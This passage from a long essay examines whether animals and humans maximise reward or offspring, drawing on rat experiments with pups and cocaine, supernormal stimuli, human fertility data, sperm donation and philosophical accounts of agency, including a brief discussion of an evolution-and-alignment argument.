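Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a more informative case in 1986. A woman with an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain found that it also produced erotic sensations. She began stimulating herself throughout the day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the device. She lived at home and had many other things to do, so her behaviour can't be explained by a lack of alternatives, as it might be for an animal in an empty cage. But she sometimes begged her family to limit her access to the device, and later demanded it back. This resembles the pigeon that prefers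 the larger reward from a distance and takes the smaller one when it is close. She was maximising something only when the device was within reach.

### Pups as a reward

Drugs and electrodes act directly on the reward signal, but experimenters can also test whether the young themselves are rewarding. In *Babies by bar-press* (1969), W. E. Wilsoncroft let mother rats press a bar to receive pups. The mothers carried the pups to the nest and returned for more, and one pressed the bar 684 times in three hours.

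No rat could raise hundreds of pups, and many of the pups that arrived were not her own. She kept collecting the reward, a real pup rather than a drug, long after it could add to her offspring. In her ancestors' environment, a pup lying near the nest would usually have been the mother's own or a relative's, and there were never hundreds of them. A reward for retrieving every pup within reach would therefore have helped those mothers reproduce.

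Pups are more rewarding to some females than to others. *Wired for motherhood* describes an experiment in which nursing mice pressed a lever for a pup much more often than virgins did. In *Distal Pup Cues Evoke Dopamine Responses in Hormonally Primed Rats*, Afonso, Shams and colleagues (2013) found that signs of pups raised dopamine in rats that had received the relevant hormones but had never had contact with pups. This result provides the separate measurement of reward that the comparison needs, and it suggests that a female doesn't have to learn that pups are worth approaching.

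Experience can also make pups rewarding, without the hormones of pregnancy. Seip's *Behavioral and neuroanatomical substrates contributing to motivation in the postpartum female rat* reports that virgin rats with only brief exposure to pups came to prefer a place associated with them as strongly as new mothers did. In the wild, a female who spends time among pups is probably living with relatives, so finding pups rewarding may also have helped her genes to spread. But this response could equally be a by-product of a system that evolved for mothers.

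### Pups against cocaine

In *Comparison of two positive reinforcing stimuli*, Mattson and colleagues (2001) trained mother rats to associate one chamber with three pups and another with an injection of 10 milligrams of cocaine per kilogram of body weight, then let them choose between the chambers. Mothers tested eight days after giving birth preferred the pup chamber, while those tested after 10 or 16 days preferred the cocaine chamber.

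Seip and Morrell (2007), in *Increasing the incentive salience of cocaine challenges preference for pup- over cocaine-associated stimuli*, injected cocaine into the abdomen instead of under the skin and used brief sessions. The stronger drug effect changed the balance between pups and cocaine but did not reverse the trend.

| Mothers | Preferred cocaine chamber | Preferred pup chamber | Neither |
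|---|---|---|---|
| Early after birth | 31% | 27% | 42% |
| Late after birth | 60% | 5% | 35% |

Whether mothers prefer pups to cocaine in the first week or so depends on the dose, on how the drug enters the body and on the individual mother. But at both doses, mothers were more likely to choose pups early on than later.

In these tests the chambers contained neither pups nor cocaine, so a mother's choice reflects what she had learned to expect in each one. Her choice also did her pups no harm. In a separate experiment ten days after birth, about half of the mothers preferred the cocaine chamber, but they built nests, retrieved pups and nursed just as well as the others. A mother can therefore prefer the place where she received cocaine without being willing to neglect her pups for it.

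*Brain Reward Pathway Dysfunction in Maternal Depression and Addiction* describes rats that had learned to give themselves cocaine before becoming pregnant. They took more of it during pregnancy and less after giving birth, as we would expect if pups competed with the drug. Cocaine also disrupts a mother's care while it is in her blood, and normal care resumes as the level falls.

As with brain stimulation, whether rats choose cocaine depends partly on the alternatives. Magalie Lenoir and colleagues reported in *Intense sweetness surpasses cocaine reward* (2007) that 94% of their rats preferred water sweetened with saccharin to cocaine. Saccharin has no calories and does no more for a rat's offspring than cocaine does, so this result doesn't support the view that animals maximise offspring. It does suggest that cocaine looks irresistible partly because many experiments offer nothing better.

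### Why mothers come to prefer the drug

Selection may have made pups highly rewarding while they are helpless, and less so as they grow. Mothers would then come to prefer cocaine because pups had become less rewarding. The shift could also occur if cocaine became more rewarding after the first week, but Seip's experiments count against that. When the alternative was a chamber associated with salt water, mothers preferred the cocaine chamber about as strongly at both stages, and 83% chose it at the most attractive dose. Researchers have also found no important difference between the stages in how mothers' bodies process the drug.

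In the cocaine experiments, pups and mothers aged together, so we can't tell whether older pups are less attractive to any female or mothers become less responsive whatever the pups' age. *Interaction between Postpartum Stage and Litter Age on Maternal Caregiving* describes an experiment that swapped litters so that mothers one or eight days after birth cared for pups aged one or eight days. The mother's stage affected how long she spent with the pups, but mostly in combination with the pups' age. The reward of being with pups therefore doesn't seem to simply wear off on a fixed schedule.

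The mother's brain also seems to actively reduce care as time passes. Pereira and Morrell (2009), in *The changing role of the medial preoptic area*, temporarily silenced a part of the hypothalamus that helps to start maternal behaviour. When they did this in mothers late in the postpartum period, care rose back to its early level. The same area therefore promotes care at first and inhibits it later. It would be surprising for silencing one small area to restore care if maternal reward had merely faded through boredom or exhaustion.

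The timing is a problem for the simplest explanation, that pups stay most rewarding for as long as they need care. Care in rodents can continue for up to four weeks, according to *Weaning Age Effects in Mice* (2009), but mothers preferred cocaine to pups well before that, and pups still need milk at 16 days.

But a pup that still needs its mother may not need her all the time. Suppose that on day 3 another hour in the nest would add 0.2 to the number of pups she can expect to raise, while an hour of feeding would add 0.05 to a later litter. She should stay with the pups. If another hour in the nest would add only 0.02 by day 16, she should go and feed, then return to nurse. Selection could produce this change by lowering the reward for constant contact from, say, 8 units to 4 while the reward for feeding stayed at 5. There would have been no selection for keeping the reward for pups above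 cocaine's, at 6 units, because rats' ancestors didn't have cocaine.

This explanation fits the joined view well. An animal that maximised offspring would ignore the drug at both stages. An animal that maximised reward, but whose rewards had not been shaped by selection, could just as easily have preferred cocaine early and pups late. Only the joined view predicts that pups will attract a mother most when they are most helpless, and that she may still prefer the drug. But the experiments don't measure how many offspring she would lose by each choice, so the match in timing is only approximate.

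### Whether pups and cocaine share a scale

Pereira and Morrell (2020) later used the same kind of choice to study which brain areas affect a mother's decision. On each of four days, a mother spent an hour with her eight pups in one compartment and half an hour on cocaine in another. The researchers chose a dose that would lead similar numbers of mothers to prefer each compartment. Before testing which one a mother preferred, they injected a local anaesthetic into one of three neighbouring areas at the front of her brain.

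Silencing the infralimbic cortex led seven of nine mothers to prefer the cocaine compartment, and none preferred the pups' compartment. Silencing the prelimbic cortex had the opposite effect, with five of seven preferring the pups' compartment and none the cocaine compartment. Silencing the third area made no difference to the choice. The mothers who preferred pups had still become more active with repeated doses of cocaine, so the drug did affect them.

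But neither treatment changed mothers' preferences when they chose between pups and an empty compartment, or between cocaine and salt water. Pereira and Morrell conclude that silencing these areas affected how mothers resolved the conflict between pups and cocaine without reducing the value of either. The same results could also arise if mothers valued pups and cocaine on a common scale. If silencing the infralimbic cortex lowered the value of pups from 8 to 4, pups would be worth less than cocaine, at 6, but still much more than an empty compartment, at 0. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by offering pups against a series of weaker rewards and looking for the point at which mothers switched.

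In their own cages, mothers with a silenced infralimbic cortex also neglected their pups, spending most of the time eating, drinking or resting away from them. None of the seven mothers tested gathered all eight pups into the nest, and three retrieved none.

One of Seip's results is harder to reconcile with a single scale of reward. She temporarily silenced the ventral tegmental area, which contains many of the midbrain's dopamine neurons. Mother rats lost their preference for the pup chamber and regained it when the area recovered, but virgins kept their preference for a chamber associated with cocaine. If both preferences depended on the same reward signal, silencing its source should have weakened both. Seip tested pups in mothers and cocaine in virgins, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason to doubt that a rat treats pups and cocaine as interchangeable amounts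 of the same reward.

### Oversized eggs and beer bottles

Some objects attract animals more strongly than the natural things they resemble. Biologists call these supernormal stimuli. Tinbergen described an oystercatcher, a shorebird, that ignored its own egg and tried to sit on a giant model egg it could hardly cover. Ringed plovers, whose eggs are brownish with darker spots, preferred white models with black spots.

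A simple rule could produce the oystercatcher's mistake. Suppose that its real eggs are between 5 and 6 centimetres long and that an egg attracts the bird in proportion to its length. Among real eggs, the rule causes only small mistakes. But an artificial egg 20 centimetres long attracts the bird more than three times as strongly as any real one. The rule has no upper limit because the bird's ancestors never met an object that would have made one useful. As in Samuelson and Swinkels's model, selection corrects a mistake only in situations where animals actually make it.

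The bird fails to maximise offspring when it chooses the model egg over its own. It may still be maximising reward, depending on what it finds rewarding about sitting on eggs. If the sight of a large egg is enough, the bird gets more reward from the model than its own nest could provide. If the reward comes from the feel of eggs against its skin, a model that it can't sit on properly may provide less, and then the bird is maximising neither reward nor offspring. We could learn more by giving the bird both eggs for several days and seeing whether it came to prefer its own.

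*Beetles on the bottle* (1983), by Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz, describes a case outside the laboratory in which males of a large Australian jewel beetle tried to mate with discarded beer bottles. Gwynne and Rentz set out four bottles on open ground, and within half an hour two of them had attracted males. The males did not leave until someone removed them, and ants attacked one as it clung to the glass. The bottles were shiny and brown with small bumps near the base, much like a female's wing cases. A wine bottle of a different brown did not attract the males.

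The third view gives the simplest account of this. The males respond to colour, shine and texture, which used to identify females but are now also found on bottles. Gwynne and Rentz's observations can't show whether the males are maximising reward, since a beetle would cling to the bottle whether contact was rewarding or just triggered a fixed response. If males learned from a reward that came only with successful mating, they should have given up on bottles after a few attempts. Researchers have found reward learning in other insects, so it would be worth testing whether males that have mounted a bottle are less likely to mount the next one.

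### Why such cases are rare in the wild

An inherited preference for bottles should become rarer if males with it leave fewer offspring. Selection removes disagreements between reward and offspring when they reduce the number of offspring, last for many generations and have an inherited basis. Biologists who study animals in familiar surroundings will therefore find that the two usually agree. Both the offspring view and the joined view predict this agreement, so finding it doesn't help us choose between them. Experimenters are biased towards finding disagreement, because they look for the drugs, currents and models that have the largest effects.

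In nature, a mismatch between reward and offspring can last when another species benefits from it and evolves as well. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has thrown the warbler's own eggs out of the nest, and the chick's rapid calls sound like a whole brood. Reed warblers have evolved some ability to reject cuckoo eggs, and cuckoos have evolved eggs that are harder to tell from the warblers' own. Selection has not removed the parent's response to a begging chick because the response is normally so useful, even though it sometimes leads the bird to raise another species' chick.

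Certain Australian orchids attract male wasps by imitating the scent of females, and the males try to mate with the flowers. Unlike the beetles, these males soon learn to avoid places where they have mistaken an orchid for a female. The scent still attracts them elsewhere, so learning doesn't remove the inherited response, but it keeps a male from spending all day on the same flower. It can also make him miss a chance to mate, because he may ignore a real female among the orchids.

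## What people do when sex and comfort no longer bring children

A male wasp can learn where the orchids are, but he can't learn that mating matters because it leads to offspring. People know where babies come from, can plan decades ahead, and can learn what fitness is from a little biology. If any animal could notice that one of its rewards had stopped leading to offspring, and then pursue offspring directly, it would be humans. Reliable contraception tests whether they do, because it lets people have sex without having children and spend their time and money on other things.

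### How many children people have

Demographers usually measure births by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if, at each age, she gave birth as often as women of that age do now. Where few children die, a population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the world average at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. According to N-IUSSP's *Did you know?*, which uses the same data, 131 of 237 countries and areas were below 2.1 in 2024 and held 68% of the world's people.

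The true figure may be lower. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* describes a 2026 paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who adjusted the estimate using recent birth registrations. They put world fertility in 2026 at 2.19 at most and calculate that replacement requires about 2.20, partly because more children die in poor countries. They admit that the gap is smaller than the likely error, but the downward trend is clear.

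Very low fertility is no longer limited to rich countries. The South Korean and US figures below come from La Nouvelle Tribune's *Fécondité mondiale* (2026), and the rest come from Qazinform.

| Country | Year | Births per woman |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 2026 (UN estimate) | 0.76 |
| Thailand | 2025 | 0.87 |
| Colombia | 2025 | 1.01 |
| Iran | 2025 | 1.35 |
| Tunisia | 2024 | 1.45 |
| Mexico | 2025 | 1.51 |
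| United States | 2024 | 1.6 |

People have generally had fewer children as their countries grew richer. *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) dates the first large decline in most of Europe and North America to between 1880 and 1920, and another in much of Asia and Latin America to between 1965 and 1985. In Africa, the fertility rate has dropped from almost 7 children per woman in the 1970s to almost 4, according to Our World in Data. We would expect the opposite from an animal that turned extra resources into extra young.

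But low average fertility doesn't prove that anyone is failing to maximise offspring. Fitness is relative, so a Thai woman with two children is doing well by local standards. The fertility rate also drops temporarily when women postpone births, even if they end up with as many children as their mothers had. To test the offspring view, we need to know whether people could leave more descendants by having more children.

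### Whether fewer children mean more descendants

The best defence of the offspring view is that parents with small families invest more in each child. As with the great tits, the largest brood may not be the best one. People do face a trade-off of this kind. *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* estimates that each additional sibling reduced a person's own number of children by 0.07. To see how much this matters, suppose that an only child goes on to have 2.5 children on average. Parents with n children would then have

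n × (2.5 − 0.07(n − 1))

grandchildren. Two children would give them about 4.9 grandchildren and eight would give them about 16. The total would keep rising until they had 18 children. A trade-off can be real and still be far too weak to justify a family of two.

The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and three colleagues tested the defence in 1995, using interviews with 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. If small families were the best strategy, men with a moderate number of children should have had the most grandchildren, but they didn't. Men from smaller families had more education and higher incomes, but this did not lead them to have enough extra children to make up for having fewer siblings.

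Counting grandchildren might be too early, since an advantage in wealth could take longer to increase the number of descendants. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, therefore used Swedish national registers to trace the descendants of 13,672 people, born at Uppsala's university hospital between 1915 and 1929, up to 2009. The parents of these people had 3.2 children on average, the people themselves had 1.7, and their children had 1.8.

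Small families did help their descendants succeed socially and economically. After allowing for social class, people from families with one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families with seven or more. They were also more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. Much of this advantage lasted into later generations, and it was largest in families that were already well off.

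Goodman and colleagues estimated a person's fitness by multiplying the number of further children each living descendant could expect by that descendant's relatedness to the person, then adding up the results. A grandson who could expect 1.2 more children would add 1.2 × 1/4 = 0.3. Estimated fitness rose almost in a straight line with number of children, even for the largest families, and the relationship had the same shape for people from richer and poorer backgrounds. The correlation was 0.84.

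Richer families had fewer great-grandchildren by 2009, mostly because they had children later in life. Having children later would put them behind in a growing population but could help in a shrinking one. If each generation is 15% smaller than the last, a lineage that breeds every 25 years goes through six generations in 150 years and shrinks to 38% of its original size, while one that breeds every 30 years goes through five and shrinks to 44%.

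Smaller families could still leave more descendants in the long run if their greater wealth protects them from disasters too rare to appear in a century of Swedish records, but the protection would have to be enormous. If larger families leave 20% more descendants in each generation, they have about 6.2 times as many after ten generations. A disaster at that point would have to spare members of the richer families more than six times as often to reverse the difference. This seems unlikely to explain why people use contraception, although data from one Swedish city can't rule it out everywhere.

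Having fewer children who reproduce may also, in some cases, not reduce the number of grandchildren. *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models* reports that men with a son who became a celibate monk had more grandchildren than other men with the same number of children. In its strictest comparison, of 236 men with at least two sons, the monks' fathers had an estimated 14% more grandchildren, but the data were compatible with anything from 14% fewer to 51% more. Even a reliable result would concern one custom in one society and tell us little about couples who stop at one child.

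### Whether people ever had the best number of children

Kaplan and colleagues propose something close to the view that people maximised offspring until contraception arrived. Among hunter-gatherers, they argue, wealth consisted mostly of food. A well-fed woman conceived sooner after each birth, so more food led to more children without her planning it. Parents also did more to teach a child when skills brought a larger return.

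Once people held wealth as money and property, conception no longer depended on income, because a woman's body responds to food and breastfeeding but not to wealth. Parents were still inclined to invest in their children's skills, and modern labour markets reward education so highly that there is no obvious point at which to stop investing. Parents therefore have fewer children and spend more on each. This is another case of mismatch, in which the desire to help one's children succeed plays the same role as the liking for food in Samuelson and Swinkels's model.

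*The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival* examined countries in sub-Saharan Africa and found that even in the one with the highest mortality, where almost one child in four died before the age of five, women had far fewer children than would have maximised the number who survived. Studies of hunter-gatherers and traditional farmers have mostly found a weak trade-off between fertility and child survival, or none. The Dogon of Mali are an exception, perhaps because each additional child in a Dogon family raised the odds of a child's death by 26%.

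These calculations count surviving children and may miss harm to the mother's own health, so the true optimum could be lower. Conditions in present-day Africa may also differ from ancestral ones. Still, we can't assume that traditional birth rates were optimal just because they were high. The National Research Council's *Offspring* (2003) suggests that people began to fall short of the maximum once they could inherit wealth, long before modern contraception. Some herders appear to marry fewer wives than they could afford, so that each child inherits more livestock.

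### High status and few children

In many traditional societies, men with more wealth and power had more children. In 1986 the population researcher Daniel Vining pointed out that this relationship had weakened or reversed in modern societies, where wealthier people often had smaller families. He called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology.

The anthropologist Daniel Pérusse replied in 1993 with data on the sex lives of men in Quebec. High-status men had no more children than other men, but Pérusse also estimated how many conceptions each man would have caused without contraception. If each act of intercourse has a 3% chance of conception, and at most one conception is counted per partner, a man who has sex 100 times with one partner has an expected total of 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.95. The expected total rises to 5 × (1 − 0.97²⁰), or about 2.3, if he has sex 20 times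 with each of five partners.

Status accounted for as much as 62% of the variation among men on Pérusse's measure. If the men reported their sex lives accurately, this suggests that the desires for status and sex still work together much as they would have before contraception. That is good evidence for an evolved mechanism, but it doesn't show that these men were maximising offspring, because they or their partners could have stopped using contraception.

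Vining's pattern also depends on the country, the sex and the measure of success. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* compared brothers and found that those with the lowest scores on a military test had 0.58 fewer children than those with average scores, while those with the highest scores had 0.14 more. Goodman and colleagues likewise found that men from poorer families had fewer children, largely because more of them were childless.

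Selection continues in these populations regardless of what people want. Sean Byars and colleagues reported in 2010 that selection among American women favoured earlier first births, lower cholesterol and slightly shorter height. In Iceland, Augustine Kong and colleagues reported in 2017 that people with more of the genetic variants associated with more years of education tended to have fewer children, and that these variants had become slightly rarer over the twentieth century.

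A stronger desire for children could spread in the same way. Suppose 10% of people have such a desire, all their children inherit it, and it leads them to have 20% more children than everyone else. After ten generations they would make up about 41% of the population. Real desires aren't inherited this reliably, and culture can change them within a single generation, so this is an upper limit on how quickly selection might work. We also wouldn't expect such a desire to spread if everyone were already maximising offspring.

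### The neglected option of sperm donation

People who have few children can often cite the money and effort it takes to raise them. Sperm donation spares a man most of both, because other people bear and bring up the children. Egg donation is less convenient, since it involves hormone injections and a minor operation.

British clinics are allowed to use one man's sperm to create up to ten families. If each family had 1.5 children, he would have 15 genetic children in return for some tests and a series of visits. That is around ten times the usual number, and most of the children would grow up with parents who badly wanted them. A man who cared above all about descendants should be eager to apply, yet only a few hundred new donors register in Britain each year.

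Clinics turn some men away as sperm donors because of age, disease or poor sperm quality, and legal limits prevent donors from having hundreds of children. In 2023 Allan Pacey and colleagues reported that of 11,712 men who had applied to the sperm bank Cryos in Denmark and the United States, fewer than 4% ended up providing sperm that the bank released for treatment. But more than half of the applicants withdrew by choice, even though they had been interested enough to apply.

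Other men may find donating sperm embarrassing, dislike the thought that a stranger could contact them in eighteen years, or have a partner who objects. These drawbacks are real, but they would matter little to someone whose main goal was offspring. The simplest explanation is that most men don't want genetic children they will never know. Our ancestors had no sperm banks, so selection could not have made men excited about donating.

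A few men show how many children one man can have. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered Jonathan Meijer to stop donating sperm to new prospective parents, after he fathered at least 550 children and misled parents about the number. Donald Cline, a fertility doctor in Indiana, secretly used his own sperm on patients in the 1970s and 1980s, and DNA tests have identified more than 90 of his children. Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, said in 2024 that he had more than 100 biological children in twelve countries.

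These totals don't show what the men were pursuing. Cline said he had wanted to help women who badly wanted a baby. Durov said he first donated to help a friend, and continued after a doctor told him that good donor sperm was scarce. A man who seeks enjoyment can have hundreds of children if he donates sperm because he enjoys being needed, or none if he enjoys sex and uses a condom.

### People who do aim at descendants

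Some people seem to want descendants for their own sake. In 2014 Thai police discovered that Mitsutoki Shigeta, a wealthy Japanese man in his twenties, had fathered more than a dozen babies through surrogate mothers. The founder of a clinic he had used said Shigeta wanted ten to fifteen babies a year for the rest of his life. The National Research Council's book lists harems of 4,000 to 16,000 women kept by rulers of early states, and describes how officials controlled access to the women in ways that favoured conception.

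Even so, wanting many children is different from wanting fitness. A king may want them because he needs heirs to secure his throne, and his harem also displays his power. Someone who pursued inclusive fitness would care about a niece half as much as a child, and about a cousin a quarter as much, even before having children. Many parents instead describe a sudden change in their feelings during pregnancy or at the birth. We would expect this if selection had given people a strong attachment to their own babies, but someone who was already pursuing fitness would have no reason to change.

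Reproductive success is also a poor test of whether someone is pursuing fitness, because they could be pursuing it incompetently. Suppose a man has casual sex every night in the hope of fathering children, then learns that he would father more by saving his sperm for a clinic. If he cheerfully gives up sex, his goal is offspring. If he finds a reason to carry on, he also wanted the sex, perhaps more than the children.

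Some people probably pass this test, since the world has so many people. They show that a human mind can adopt fitness as a goal. But a person can adopt almost any goal, including collecting every stamp issued in Peru, so their existence doesn't show that selection gave people in general the goal of having offspring.

### Whether human numbers count as success

Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that critics who focus on condoms are using the wrong measure of alignment. He uses "alignment" to mean agreement between what selection favours and what the minds it produced bring about, and he proposes measuring it by the number of copies of human genes. There are more than 8 billion people, which he estimates is over 10,000 times the expected population of a typical great ape species. On his view, it doesn't matter whether people think about fitness, because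 the desires they do have led to one of the greatest successes in the history of mammals.

Cannell adds that if clever brains tended to turn animals away from reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of intelligent species that had lost interest in having young, and we know of none. He concedes that we could only be here to ask the question if our own ancestors had kept reproducing, which weakens the evidence considerably. The absence of ruins may also just mean that intelligent species are rare, since we know of only one.

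One objection is that selection doesn't favour a larger total number of offspring across a species. A reader replying to Cannell describes a gene that helps its carriers reproduce more than others but lowers everyone's number of offspring. Suppose carriers always have 5% more offspring than non-carriers, but everyone's offspring fall by 20% by the time the whole species carries the gene. Each animal then leaves 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 times as many offspring as before. The gene spreads anyway, as tree trunks did in Sotala's example. A gene with the opposite effects would disappear, even though it would have made the species more numerous.

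Cannell replies that selection also acts on groups and species, which is why organisms have defences against genes that spread at their expense. He also thinks the exact measure doesn't matter, because humans do well on any reasonable one. The first reply has some merit, although most biologists expect selection between species to be much weaker than selection within them. In the second, he overlooks a problem with relative fitness. If everyone has twice as many descendants, nobody's share of the next generation changes. Average relative fitness stays the same however large the human population becomes, so we can't use population size to judge whether individuals are maximising their own relative fitness.

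People aren't trying to increase the total human population either. Another reader suggested measuring a species' success by its combined body mass, and only cattle rank above humans on that measure. Cattle are so numerous because people breed them for food, not because cows are trying to maximise the number of cattle. Human numbers grew because of farming, clean water and medicine. Parents wanted to keep their children alive, and that desire did serve reproduction, but the people who developed vaccines weren't trying to increase their own share of the gene pool.

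Past growth is also a weak guide to what people will do with new options. Cannell notes that forms of the condom are at least 5,000 years old. But cheap, reliable contraception is new, and so are pensions and long careers for women. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the population to peak at about 9 billion in around 2056, while the United Nations expects a peak of 10.29 billion in 2084. A decline after either peak would not erase the success Cannell describes, but the forecasts suggest that the desires behind it led to population growth partly because people had few ways to satisfy them without having children.

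Cannell's last defence is that if too many people stopped reproducing, genes for consciously wanting descendants would spread. That could happen, as the calculation above suggests. Those future people would then pursue offspring, because their ancestors had outreproduced rivals who did not.

### Whether people pursue status instead

*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* instead proposes that selection did give people one broad goal, social status. It starts from how well people recognise status in unfamiliar forms. Status can depend on cattle, medals, scientific citations or a reputation on an internet forum whose members have never seen each other. People also plan for it over decades, in careers that didn't exist a century ago. Alexander had already suggested that people seek something like status rather than reproductive success.

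The essay contrasts sexual attraction with the desire for prestige. A man who finds a woman attractive usually still does after learning that she is infertile, so his desire seems to respond to certain features of her appearance rather than to fertility itself. But someone who wants prestige will lose interest in a badge once it no longer impresses anyone. If so, selection can produce a desire for something abstract, and we can't explain why people don't desire fitness just by saying it is too abstract.

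The idea would also explain much of the evidence on fertility. Goodman and colleagues found that small families raised the social position of descendants but not their number. Parents who wanted status for themselves and their children would choose small families in modern Sweden and large ones wherever a large family brought respect.

But "status" may be a name we give to whatever people seek from one another. The essay raises this worry, and one reader added that people who learn that grooming is a sign of rank in other primates don't start looking for someone to groom them. Another reader doubted that most people have a single desire for status. They may want to be liked by friends, admired at work and feared by an enemy, and these wants can conflict. It is hard to test whether people pursue status until someone defines it independently of what they pursue.

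Steven Byrnes, who writes about the brain basis of social instincts, replied with a possible mechanism. He thinks the brain produces reward when we sense that another person, especially a friend or someone we admire, feels good about us. This begins with meetings in person and extends to similar situations, such as praise online. The mechanism can make people want approval because other people's reactions signal it, but it could not make them want inclusive fitness, which nothing in daily life signals in the same way. If Byrnes is right, the desire for status is an example of selection working through reward and is compatible with the joined view.

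### Whether low fertility supports the reward view

People who use contraception are often said to choose pleasure over offspring. This is plausible for sex, since they keep the pleasure and avoid the pregnancy. But low fertility alone only counts against the claim that people maximise offspring. To support the claim that they maximise reward, we would need to know that smaller families bring them more reward.

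In a 2004 study by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, 909 working women in Texas recalled how they had felt during the previous day. Looking after their children ranked twelfth out of sixteen activities for pleasure, below watching television and preparing food. If reward means momentary pleasure, women with fewer children might well get more of it, and the many people who go to great trouble and expense to have children, including through years of fertility treatment, are not maximising it. Perhaps they want children more than they enjoy them, or the pleasure comes later in life. Both explanations may be true, but each changes what "reward" means. If the meaning can change to fit both parents and the childless, the claim that people maximise reward doesn't predict what either group will do.

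Many people also have fewer children than they want. Kaplan and colleagues argue that long education and the search for a suitable partner lead people to start late, when conceiving is harder. Suppose ten couples each want two children. Without good contraception, two couples have an unplanned third child and two start too late and have only one, so the average is still 2. Good contraception prevents the unplanned births but doesn't help the late starters, so the average falls to 1.8 even though every couple still wants two. The couples with one child may have less reward as well as fewer offspring.

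People may also mostly follow the example of those around them. *The Cultural Evolution of Low Fertility* argues that industrialisation replaced social networks full of relatives with networks of mostly unrelated people. Friends and colleagues, unlike relatives, have no genetic interest in one another's children, so the family size people consider normal could fall over several generations. Someone in such a society might have two children because everyone else does, without comparing the rewards of two and four. Approval from others could itself be rewarding, but that would have to be shown separately.

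Payments for births offer a rough test of whether people weigh children against comfort. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, South Korea spent almost $270 billion over sixteen years on encouraging births, and fertility kept falling. The country had roughly six and a half million births in that time, so the spending came to about $40,000 per birth, far less than it costs to bring up a child there. A parent who compared rewards carefully could have taken the money into account and still stopped at one, so the fall in fertility doesn't show that people don't weigh children against money.

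## How to choose between two descriptions of the same behaviour

A parent who turns down $40,000 and stops at one child might be maximising reward, seeking status or copying the neighbours. All three descriptions fit the decision, and the behaviour of rats, beetles and birds can also be described in more than one way. To choose between descriptions, we have to decide what a good one should do.

We can judge a description of an animal's behaviour by how well it predicts what the animal does in its usual surroundings, how well it predicts what the animal will do in new ones, how briefly it summarises the behaviour, or how closely it matches the mechanism inside the animal. A description that does well by one of these standards can do badly by another. For example, a complete diagram of a rat's neurons would match the mechanism, but nobody could use it to predict where the rat will feed tonight.

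A kangaroo rat may stay in its burrow when the moon is full. Where predators hunt at night, an ecologist can predict this by working out what would bring the rat the most offspring, without knowing anything about its brain. Soon after those predators have left, this method would wrongly predict that the rat will go out to feed. It would probably be right about the rats living there many generations later, because selection will favour those that go out. To predict what this rat will do tonight, we need to know how moonlight affects it. So two biologists can disagree about whether the rat maximises offspring because they are predicting different things.

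### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) uses successful prediction to test whether something has goals. Taking what he calls the intentional stance towards an animal means treating it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett argues that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way really does have beliefs and desires, "whatever its innards" (*Precis of the intentional stance*, 1988). He applies the method to people, most other mammals and even clams, which keep their shells shut until they are "convinced" that danger has passed.

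Dennett contrasts this with two other ways of predicting. From the design stance, you assume that a thing will do what it is designed to do. For example, you can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, that method fails, and you have to use the physical stance, working out the result from physics.

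An electrode in a mother rat's brain is a little like the helium, because we can no longer predict what she will do from what maternal behaviour is for. But we don't have to resort to physics. Rats trade stimulation against sugar in an orderly way, so we can still treat her as an agent as long as we add the current to the things she wants.

Dennett's rule for the intentional stance is to attribute to an agent the desires it ought to have. For people, he starts with survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. The list includes both comfort and procreation, and he doesn't rank them, so we can't tell in advance from the intentional stance whether to put reward or offspring first among an animal's desires.

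His rule about beliefs is more helpful. We should assume that an agent believes the truths that matter to it and that it could have learned from its experience. It can have false beliefs, but each one needs a specific explanation, such as a trick of the light that makes someone see a snake on a bar stool. By this rule, a rat that has pressed a lever a thousand times without a pup appearing should believe that the lever doesn't produce pups. Anyone who says the rat is pressing it for the sake of offspring has to explain why the rat still thinks pressing the lever produces pups.

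Dennett also asks for a special explanation of harmful desires, so the reward view has something to explain too. But its explanation is easier to give, because the current acts on circuits that normally make food and pups attractive, and experimenters can check this without relying on the lever presses they want to explain.

### Treating the animal as an agent and treating selection as one

Biologists often say a cactus has spines in order to protect itself, although nobody thinks a cactus deliberates. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha calls this "agential thinking" and asks when it is justified. As Robert Wilson explains in a review of the book, Okasha distinguishes treating an evolved organism as an agent from treating natural selection itself as one. Okasha thinks the first is often justified and the second often leads to confusion.

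The claim that animals maximise offspring can easily shift from being about selection to being about what animals want. But even if we say that selection "wants" offspring and designed the rat, it doesn't follow that the rat wants offspring, just as a breeder who wants pale moths doesn't produce moths that want to be pale.

Paternotte points out another way that maximising by selection can differ from maximising by individuals. Selection could be increasing some quantity while most individuals fall well short of maximising it. Suppose that half the rats in a population leave 6 offspring each and the other half leave 2, and that each offspring inherits its fertility from a single parent. The average is 4. In the next generation, three-quarters of the rats are of the more fertile type, so the average rises to 5. It rises only because half of the original rats left fewer offspring than the other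 half. If we treated selection as an agent trying to raise the average, we would learn nothing about what any one of those rats was trying to do.

According to Okasha, we can treat an organism as an agent only if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its different traits evolved because they contributed to a single goal. A rat's liking for pups, fear of cats and ability to run a fever probably all evolved because they increased fitness, so she has unity of purpose if the goal is offspring. Reward does not unify these traits in the same way, because a fever need not work through reward. The offspring description therefore covers more of the animal, even if nothing in her brain represents that goal.

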